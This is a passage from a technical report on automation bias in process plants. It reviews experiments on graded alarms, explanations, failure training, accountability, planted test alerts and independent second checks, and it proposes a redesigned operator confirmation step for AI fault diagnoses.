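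The aid used a fixed formula rather than machine learning, and the researchers tied its confidence to the difficulty of each problem. Participants had only eight seconds to act on the advice, which may be too little time to work out what a confidence figure implies. An operator with ten minutes might use it better. Still, the result gives vendors reason to doubt that adding a percentage to an alert will lead people to trust it the right amount.

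Graded alarms sort the same information into two or three categories. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, tested them in the simulated chemical plant with the containers. Sixty people worked with a conventional alarm system. For some, every alert was red. For others, alerts were red when a defect was likely and amber when it was only possible. Both versions raised alerts for 68 of every 100 containers. In the graded version, 16 of these alerts were red, 14 of them correct, and 52 were amber.

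| | Single type of alarm | Graded: amber | Graded: red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check possible: accepted | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Check possible: checked first | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Check possible: accepted unchecked | 1% | 1% | 63% |

When people couldn't check alerts, graded alarms led to fewer wrong decisions, because red and amber gave them a reason to treat alerts differently. When people could check, wrong decisions were few with either type of alarm, and graded alarms didn't measurably reduce them. They did save time, so people got more of their other work done. That time is valuable to an operator who has more alerts than she can check.

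The remaining commission errors probably moved into the red category. Two of the 16 red alarms were false, and people accepted 63% of red alarms without looking. If they could not guess which were false, they would have accepted one or two false alarms per 100 containers. This trade-off is good for a factory that reworks containers but would be bad for a plant where a red alert can trigger a shutdown. Engineers should therefore consider the consequences of an error as well as the likelihood of a fault when deciding which alerts an operator may accept unchecked.

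The benefit also depends on how quick and reliable the check is. In this experiment it was quick and always gave the right answer, but Wiczorek and Manzey note that evidence in real process plants is harder to reach and interpret. They describe an earlier experiment by Bustamante in which checking still left people at least 12% uncertain, and users of graded alarms gained nothing from being able to check. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey later studied how the benefit depends on the mix of alerts and the cost of checking.

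### When explanations help

The Siemens experiment in Section 5 is the best industrial evidence that explanations reduce the error. Factory workers who saw a heat map followed fewer of the model's wrong predictions than those who saw only a score, but the same kind of map did not have this effect on radiologists.

The difference is probably due to what people could check with the map. A factory worker could usually settle the matter with one look at the marked part of the board, but a shadow on a lung can remain ambiguous to a radiologist even after a long look. An explanation makes checking easier when it leads to a decisive check, but it may only make the model seem better informed when the evidence is ambiguous.

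Pharmer and colleagues define transparency as information about an automated system that helps people understand it and trust it appropriately. They cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which greater transparency made people working with automation more accurate (a large effect) and faster (a medium effect). It also made them depend more on the automation. Greater dependence is useful when people are too sceptical, but it could increase commission errors in a plant where operators already accept nearly every alert.

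The first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues shows how hard it is to isolate the effect. In an earlier study of the ship-steering task, people followed the aid's advice only 71% of the time, although it was right 87% of the time. This time, the researchers told 72 students beforehand that the aid's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. The students followed the advice more often than people in the earlier study and steered more safely.

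But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the rules of navigation. The students may have followed it more because they understood it, or because its advice now agreed more often with rules they had just learned. The problem in the earlier study was that participants had followed the aid too little, so the improvement doesn't show that explanations help people reject wrong advice.

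For industrial alerts, this suggests judging an explanation by whether it helps the operator check the alert. If the explanation is "If the valve is blocked, the flow will be below 100", she can read the flow without relying on the model, and a reading of 100 or more would prove the alert wrong. She can't do this with "Flow and pressure contributed 70% of the score", which only describes the model. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of explanation.

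### Redesigning the confirmation of a "blocked valve"

In this invented example, nitrogen flows through a control valve and then a flow meter into a storage tank, where it keeps air away from a flammable liquid. The normal flow is 100 units. When the tank pressure begins to fall, an AI system diagnoses a partly blocked valve and recommends opening a bypass around it. The main alternative explanation is a leak in the tank roof.

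Tank pressure falls whether the valve is blocked or the roof leaks. If the valve is blocked, less nitrogen gets through and the meter reads perhaps 40. If the roof leaks, the controller opens the valve wider to keep up the pressure, and the meter reads perhaps 130. In this example the AI is wrong, and the tank is leaking. Opening the bypass would push more nitrogen out through the roof, where it could displace the oxygen around anyone working there.

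The original design shows the operator the message "Blocked valve, 91%. Open bypass?" next to a confirm button and a reject button. The reject button opens a box for entering a reason. The operator glances at the pressure trend, sees the fall she expects, and confirms.

The redesigned step works as follows:

1. The alert says that tank pressure is falling and how long the operator has to respond. It doesn't yet name a cause.
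2. The same screen shows the past hour's trends for tank pressure, nitrogen flow and valve position.
3. The operator types in the flow and chooses "blocked valve", "leak" or "can't tell".
4. The AI's diagnosis appears, together with the flow that each fault would produce.
5. If her answer and the AI's agree, the screen shows the recommended action and she can accept or reject it with equal effort. If they disagree, or if she can't tell, the bypass stays shut and a colleague inspects the tank from a safe position.
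6. If she doesn't respond in time, the bypass also stays shut, and the tank's ordinary low-pressure protection takes over.

If the tank's roof is leaking, the operator types the flow reading, 130, and probably chooses "leak" before seeing the AI's diagnosis. When the AI then wrongly names a blocked valve, the disagreement sends a colleague to the tank. The operator has to find and copy the flow reading, even if they would otherwise have looked only at the pressure or glanced at the flow without taking it in. Someone determined to trust the AI could still type 130, choose "can't tell", and persuade the colleague that the valve is blocked.

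A leak between the valve and the flow meter would also make the meter read low, so a reading of 40 rules out a leaking roof but not a leaking pipe. If the meter has failed, the operator and the AI may both be wrong. Engineers need to work out which other explanations each reading can rule out before they write the confirmation screen. For some pairs of faults, only a person at the equipment can tell which one has occurred.

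The table shows how much evidence supports each element. "Untested" means only that none of the studies described here tried it.

| Element | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens until the operator confirms | Tested in process control | 14 of 58 students still confirmed a wrong diagnosis |
| Readings shown beside the alert | Tested in process control | Access to evidence nearly ended wrongful dismissal, but many people still accepted alarms that were usually right |
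| Own diagnosis before the AI's | Tested elsewhere | Less over-reliance in an online task, though some doctors abandoned correct answers |
| Recommended action held back at first | Tested elsewhere | Wrong recommendations did pilots more harm than wrong information alone |
| Typing in the decisive reading | Untested | |
| Showing what the rival fault would look like | Untested | Medicine has a similar rule about naming an alternative |
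| Equal effort to accept and reject | Untested | |
| The whole sequence together | Untested | |

"Tested in process control" here means tested on students in simulations with conventional aids. Even the elements with that label have no proven effect on licensed operators who use a learned model. Elements that work separately could also interfere with each other when combined, and six steps might annoy a crew so much that they choose "blocked valve" every time to finish sooner.

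The sequence might take 30 seconds longer than a plain button when the two answers agree, and ten minutes or more when someone has to visit the tank. An operator who gets six alerts an hour can spare the extra three minutes that the 30-second delays add up to, but would not have time for the sequence at the rate of the Toledo flood. Under the rule in Section 2, a plant should reserve the full sequence for actions that could do serious harm if the diagnosis is wrong, and keep a plain button for those that an operator can easily undo.

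## Do training, planted test alerts or a second checker help?

A redesigned confirmation screen can show operators the right reading, but they will compare it carefully with the alert only if they think the AI may be wrong. After months of correct alerts, they expect it to be right. A plant can try to counter this by having operators practise with an aid that fails, holding them accountable for their decisions, planting an occasional wrong alert to see whether they catch it, or asking a colleague to repeat the check. Researchers have tested some of these measures on students in simulated process control. The evidence for the rest comes from cockpits, a personnel-selection task and airports.

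### Practising with an aid that fails

In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey published an experiment on whether seeing an aid fail works better than being told that it might. In the experiment, 24 engineering students managed faults in AutoCAMS with a conventional diagnostic aid. The researchers told all of them beforehand that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid gave some wrong diagnoses to half of the students and was always right for the rest. The researchers then tested both groups, measuring checking and commission errors much as in the experiments in Section 3.

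Students who had been warned about wrong diagnoses and had also met some in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. The experience of failure must therefore have had an effect beyond that of the warning. The researchers expected some complacency to remain after such training.

It is much less clear that the training prevented commission errors. Manzey and colleagues give an error rate of 21% for this experiment, which is only five people. If each group had 12 students, a split of four errors to one would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit even if there was one. The students who made the error had generally checked less, which suggests that more checking would help. The lower error rate after an early failure in the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment also suggests this. The review *Complacency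 and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with these results because training can make errors rarer without eliminating them.

### Does the lesson carry over to other failures?

Bahner and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which the aid missed faults during practice instead of misdiagnosing them. All the students heard that the aid could fail, and for half of them it failed to report two of the ten practice faults. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so that nobody overlooked the misses.

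The test took place later the same day and lasted 100 minutes. It included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers counted an omission error if a value left its permitted range before the student reported a problem.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
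| Overlooked the first missed fault | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 2 of 9 | 2 of 11 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The counts for missed faults come from the published percentages. They omit, without explanation, two or three of the 12 students who only had the warning, but the difference at the first missed fault would still be fairly convincing even if both students omitted there had noticed it.

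Training on missed faults clearly helped students notice the next missed fault. Students without this training caught up after meeting one missed fault in the test. The training therefore safely taught people a lesson they would otherwise have learned from the first real miss. This may be very valuable in a plant, where the first real miss could let a tank overflow.

Seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students against its wrong diagnoses. Every student had experienced at least two missed faults before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, including one immediately before it, and 74% still followed the diagnosis. Experience with wrong diagnoses doesn't seem to help people catch missed faults either. Bahner and colleagues report that in earlier work by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not look at the plant more often when the aid was silent.

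Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good news, because it shows that people can trust one function of a system and doubt another. An aid that misses small leaks may still be excellent at diagnosing the faults it does find. In a learned model, though, these functions may be less separate than they look on the screen. If one drifting transmitter feeds both the part of the model that detects faults and the part that explains them, a missed fault is also a reason to doubt the next diagnosis.

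Juergen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell found the same gap in 2016, again with conventional automation in a simulated process. One group trained with an aid that detected and diagnosed every fault correctly, one with an aid that gave wrong diagnoses, and one with an aid that missed faults. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained on missed faults got a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. A plant that can train for only one kind of failure should therefore probably choose wrong diagnoses.

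Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. For the cooling-water assistant in Section 1, that would mean at least a blocked strainer that raises no alert, an alert when nothing is wrong, and an alert for the strainer when the pump is at fault. San Pedro Bay is a reason to add a correct alert with a wrong location. Trainers can base these cases on a conventional system's known weaknesses, but nobody has a complete list of a learned model's weaknesses, so trainers would have to keep adding cases from the plant's record of wrong alerts.

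### How long does it last?

Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same day. Sauer and his colleagues waited a week between training and testing, but their results give little reason to expect a lasting effect. The training had given their three groups different levels of trust in the aid, and those differences disappeared during the test session. The AutoCAMS results showed that trust is a poor predictor of checking, so the habit of checking may last longer than the distrust that produced it, but none of these experiments followed participants for months.

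An operator who gets six alerts an hour and works fourteen 12-hour shifts a month receives about 1,000 alerts a month, or 12,000 a year. If 99.9% of them are correct, about a dozen a year are wrong, and she may not find out about any of those. Seeing one wrong diagnosis in an annual simulator session is unlikely to offset that experience until the next session. Refresher sessions are an obvious remedy, although no experiment described here shows how often a plant would need them.

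### Do warnings work if people take them seriously?

The AutoCAMS and prescribing experiments had no group without a warning. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) included such a group in *Check the box!*, a study outside industry. Participants selected job applicants using an AI-based dashboard that analysed and displayed the applicants' data. One group received only general information about the system. Another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision.

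The warning about errors increased checking, but the reminder of responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This correlation doesn't show that the warning improved their choices, because conscientious people may both check more and choose better. Participants who received the warning believed they had decided better, but an operator who opens every reading without taking any of them in might believe the same.

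Training can also cover automation bias itself. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which some of the student participants were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system. They performed better than both a control group and participants who were only prompted to verify. The instruction reduced commission errors but not omission errors. When Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tried similar training and prompts on professional aircrews in 2001, neither had a detectable effect.

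This difference probably explains why some reviews recommend instruction and others call it useless. It is also a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies on making people aware of the bias. Awareness has helped students in a laboratory, but the one test on professionals described here found no benefit. That test may have missed a small benefit, but a plant shouldn't rely on a slide about automation bias in its induction course.

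### Making operators answer for their decisions

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their actions to someone else. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick held some students in a flight simulation accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response times or for how well they kept the aircraft on track. A further group was not held accountable for anything. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced both omission and commission errors, but accountability for response times or tracking did not.

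Control room managers could easily hold operators accountable for the wrong thing. If the weekly meeting covers only production figures and alert response times, an operator who accepts every alert within five seconds will look like the best on the crew.

The result from students hasn't held up well elsewhere. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues with professional pilots, making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the experiment hadn't caused that feeling, and careful pilots may just be more likely to have it. Together with the null result for responsibility in the personnel experiment, this suggests that an on-screen reminder that "you are responsible for this decision" will achieve little. Having a supervisor regularly pick an accepted alert and ask which readings supported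 it would be closer to what the students faced, and the questions would at least be about accuracy.

Holding operators accountable can also lead them to accept more alerts without doing any more checking. An operator who expects blame will prefer the error that is easier to defend, and "the system recommended it" is usually a better defence than "I thought the system was wrong". This might happen in a plant where the last person to ignore an alert lost his job.

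### How airports test screeners with artificial threats

A baggage screener may work for years without seeing a bomb on her X-ray screen. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts an artificial image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag during normal work. After she raises the alarm or lets the bag through, she sees a message saying that she caught or missed an artificial threat. If she raises the alarm on a bag without one, the software confirms that it inserted nothing, and someone has to search the bag.

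The screener learns whether an image was a test only after she has decided. She gains nothing by guessing that a gun is artificial, because the right response is the same either way. Planted test alerts, which are wrong alerts that a site deliberately inserts under safe conditions, should work the same way, with the operator learning that an alert was a test only after responding to it.

The best evidence that such tests could improve detection comes from a laboratory. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published experiments on the low-prevalence effect, mentioned in Section 5, in which people searched images of which only 1% or 2% contained a target. Brief bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept their misses down when targets were later rare and there was no feedback. An artificial threat every hour or so provides much less practice than these bursts, so the experiments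 make an effect at airports plausible but don't establish it.

The practice also has a drawback. Rare targets had made people less willing to report a target, though no worse at telling one from harmless clutter. The practice restored this willingness, but people who report more readily raise more false alarms as well as finding more targets. By analogy, an operator who has met several planted alerts would reject more of the wrong alerts but also more of the correct ones.

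Planted alerts would also make the system seem less reliable. If 98% of real alerts are correct and a site adds one wrong alert to every 50 real ones, only 96% of the alerts on the operator's screen are correct. With the illustrative costs in Section 2 ($50 for a check, $2,000 for a false action), checking is worthwhile at 96% but not at 98%. The planted alerts would therefore lead the operator to make checks that cost more than they save. This is a reason to plant test alerts only among alerts that could do serious damage if wrongly accepted.

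### Safeguards for a working plant

Unlike an artificial gun, a planted alert can cause harm, because an operator who accepts it may start a pump. Suppose the software reports a blocked strainer although the strainer is clear. The readings on the screen must stay real, because a false reading could hide a genuine fault. The operator can then recognize the alert as false from the normal pressure drop across the strainer. If she accepts it anyway, the software has to stop the command before it reaches the standby pump and tell her immediately that this was a test. Engineers should test that block as carefully as any other protection, because if it fails, the planted alert can have the same effect as any other wrong alert.

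A plant would need several other rules:

- Staff never run a test during a start-up, an upset, an alarm flood or a shift handover, and any real alarm cancels a test in progress.
- Somebody confirms beforehand that the equipment doesn't have the fault that the alert names.
- The test ends before anyone opens equipment or enters a hazardous area to check it.
- Test alerts stay out of the maintenance history and out of the data that engineers use to retrain the model.
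- Operators know that the plant uses test alerts, and managers use the results to improve training and screens and not to punish individuals.

The last rule makes the test results more reliable as well as fairer. If operators can lose a bonus for failing a test, they will warn each other about planted alerts, such as a false strainer alert.

The greatest danger of planted alerts is that an operator dismisses a real alert because she assumes it is a test. Keeping tests rare and not giving her a "this is a test" button both reduce this risk. It also helps if a wrong rejection has visible consequences in the follow-up, as when a screener lets a real gun through. A training simulator avoids nearly all of these problems, but it can't measure ordinary behaviour, for the reasons given in Section 4.

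### Measuring whether a confirmation step works

Managers usually have a record of how often operators accept alerts, but they can learn very little from it about whether operators check them. If the AI is right 98% of the time, an operator who checks perfectly will agree with it 98% of the time, and one who never checks will agree 100% of the time. The table also includes an operator who rejects one alert in 50 at random, perhaps because she knows that a perfect record looks suspicious, and one who checks well but is somewhat too sceptical.

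| Operator | Correct alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Never checks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Checks well, slightly too sceptical | 97% | 5% | 95% |

The perfect checker and the random rejecter have the same agreement rate. An unbroken run of acceptances also doesn't prove that an operator is failing to check. There is a 13% chance that none of 100 alerts from this AI is wrong, and in that case accepting all of them is correct.

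Planted alerts let a plant measure how often operators accept wrong alerts, because it already knows that the planted ones are wrong. Suppose operators face 60 planted alerts and accept none. If their true acceptance rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%. The plant can therefore say with 95% confidence that the acceptance rate for such alerts is below about 5%. If operators accept three of the 60, the rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

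Even the good result allows some wrong actions. If 2% of alerts are wrong and operators accept 5% of those, one alert in 1,000 leads to a wrong action, or about one every 14 twelve-hour shifts at six alerts an hour. That rate may be tolerable for a standby pump but not for an emergency shutdown.

Sixty tests also take time to collect. With one planted alert for every 50 real ones, an operator who gets 72 alerts a shift would meet 60 tests in about 42 shifts, or three months. A maintenance technician who gets two alerts a month would meet one test every two years. Pooling results is faster, but it hides differences between people. If 20 operators face three tests each and the crew accepts three of the 60 planted alerts, everyone may be checking well with an occasional slip, or 19 may be checking perfectly while one accepts everything. Airports have the same difficulty when they assess individual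 screeners with artificial threats. In a 2005 article on this practice, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger advised collecting results until the sample is large enough, and using a large, representative set of threats that takes account of how hard each image is.

Their advice to use representative threats is the hardest to follow in a plant. An alert for a blocked strainer on a pump that is switched off would fool nobody, and catching every such alert would not show that operators can catch the plausible errors a good model makes. The best source of test alerts is the plant's own history of alerts that turned out to be wrong, reused when the readings are similar. For a new model, engineers could use errors it made on old data before they installed it.

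An operator who rejects every alert would pass every test that uses planted wrong alerts, so the plant also needs to know how many correct alerts she rejects. It could estimate this by following up rejected alerts, for example by inspecting a sample of the equipment. With both figures, the plant could compare two confirmation screens, but the comparison would take a long time. Telling a 20% acceptance rate from a 10% one with reasonable certainty takes about 200 planted alerts for each screen, and more if the same few operators take them all.

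### Why two people may check less than one

If two people check each alert and each independently catches 80% of the wrong ones, together they miss only 4%. This calculation assumes that neither person checks less carefully because the other is also checking, an effect called social loafing.

In the classic experiments on social loafing, people asked to clap or shout as loudly as they could each made less noise when they thought others were joining in. The usual explanation is that their own contribution seems less necessary and nobody can tell who held back. Loafing tends to shrink or disappear when each person's contribution is identifiable. The circuit-board study in Section 5 suggests that loafing needn't be deliberate or even visible.

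In 2018, Dietlind Cymek studied people who monitored conventional automation in a simulation while doing other tasks. Those who believed that a second person was also monitoring it checked less and detected fewer of its failures than those who worked alone. Cymek writes in her title that four eyes don't see more than two if everyone turns a blind eye, but people's detection rates have to fall a long way before a second person adds nothing. If someone working alone catches 80% of wrong alerts, each member of a pair would have to drop to about 55% before the pair did no better, provided that their misses are independent.

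Real crews might do better because they talk, or worse because one person persuades the other. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews of students made as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. Mosier and colleagues found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews. Kupfer and colleagues conclude from the student experiment that working in teams was not a suitable remedy. These crews shared one cockpit and one set of displays, so any misleading message was in front of both people. The experiments are therefore good evidence about two people confirming an alert side by side, but weak evidence about a colleague who works separately.

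### When two checks are independent

Nuclear sites have long distinguished between two kinds of second check. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where closed valves initially blocked the emergency feedwater, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required reactor operators to have procedures for verifying that staff had carried out operating tasks correctly. The US Department of Energy later issued a *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification*. In independent verification, a second qualified person checks the state of a valve or switch separately from the first person in time and place. She doesn't watch him do the job, because she would then tend to see what he meant to do rather than what he did. If a mistake would do immediate and irreversible harm, two people check together before and during the action, because a later check would come too late.

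This is established practice, not experimental evidence. It also mostly concerns whether a valve is open, which a person can check by going to it. Diagnosing a fault is harder, and US reactors have a separate role for that, the shift technical advisor, introduced after the same accident. The advisor doesn't operate the controls but gives the crew an engineering assessment of what is happening to the plant.

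Two people who check an AI alert at different times and places can still both miss an error if they use the same faulty evidence. Suppose again that each of them catches 80% of wrong alerts, but that one wrong alert in ten comes from a drifting transmitter they both rely on, so neither can catch it. Even if their other misses are unrelated, the pair will miss about 11% of wrong alerts instead of 4%. Adding a third person who reads the same transmitter would hardly lower this figure.

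Two checks of an AI alert are independent only to the extent that the two people would make mistakes for different reasons. The second person should therefore use a different instrument where possible and reach her own conclusion before she sees the first person's answer or the AI's diagnosis. Each person's answer should also be recorded separately, which makes it harder for either to leave the work to the other. At Marshall, each new shift accepted the previous shift's explanation, which was column separation. A new analyst given only the pressures and the volumes pumped, and asked for the most likely cause, would have had a better chance of answering "rupture", although shared training could still have led him to the same mistake.

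The plant also has to decide what happens when the two people disagree. If either can stop the action, fewer wrong alerts will get through, but more correct ones will be rejected. Two people who each reject 5% of correct alerts will together reject nearly 10%. This is a sensible trade-off for an emergency shutdown that a false alert could trigger, provided that automatic protection remains in place, but a poor one for starting a standby pump that could prevent a loss of cooling.

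At night, many control rooms have only one operator at each console and nobody free to spend ten minutes checking someone else's alert. The best second checker is then often a colleague already out in the plant, who hasn't seen the AI's message. If the AI reports a blocked strainer, for example, the operator can ask the colleague only to read the gauge on the pipe, without mentioning the strainer, so that the AI's diagnosis can't influence the reading.
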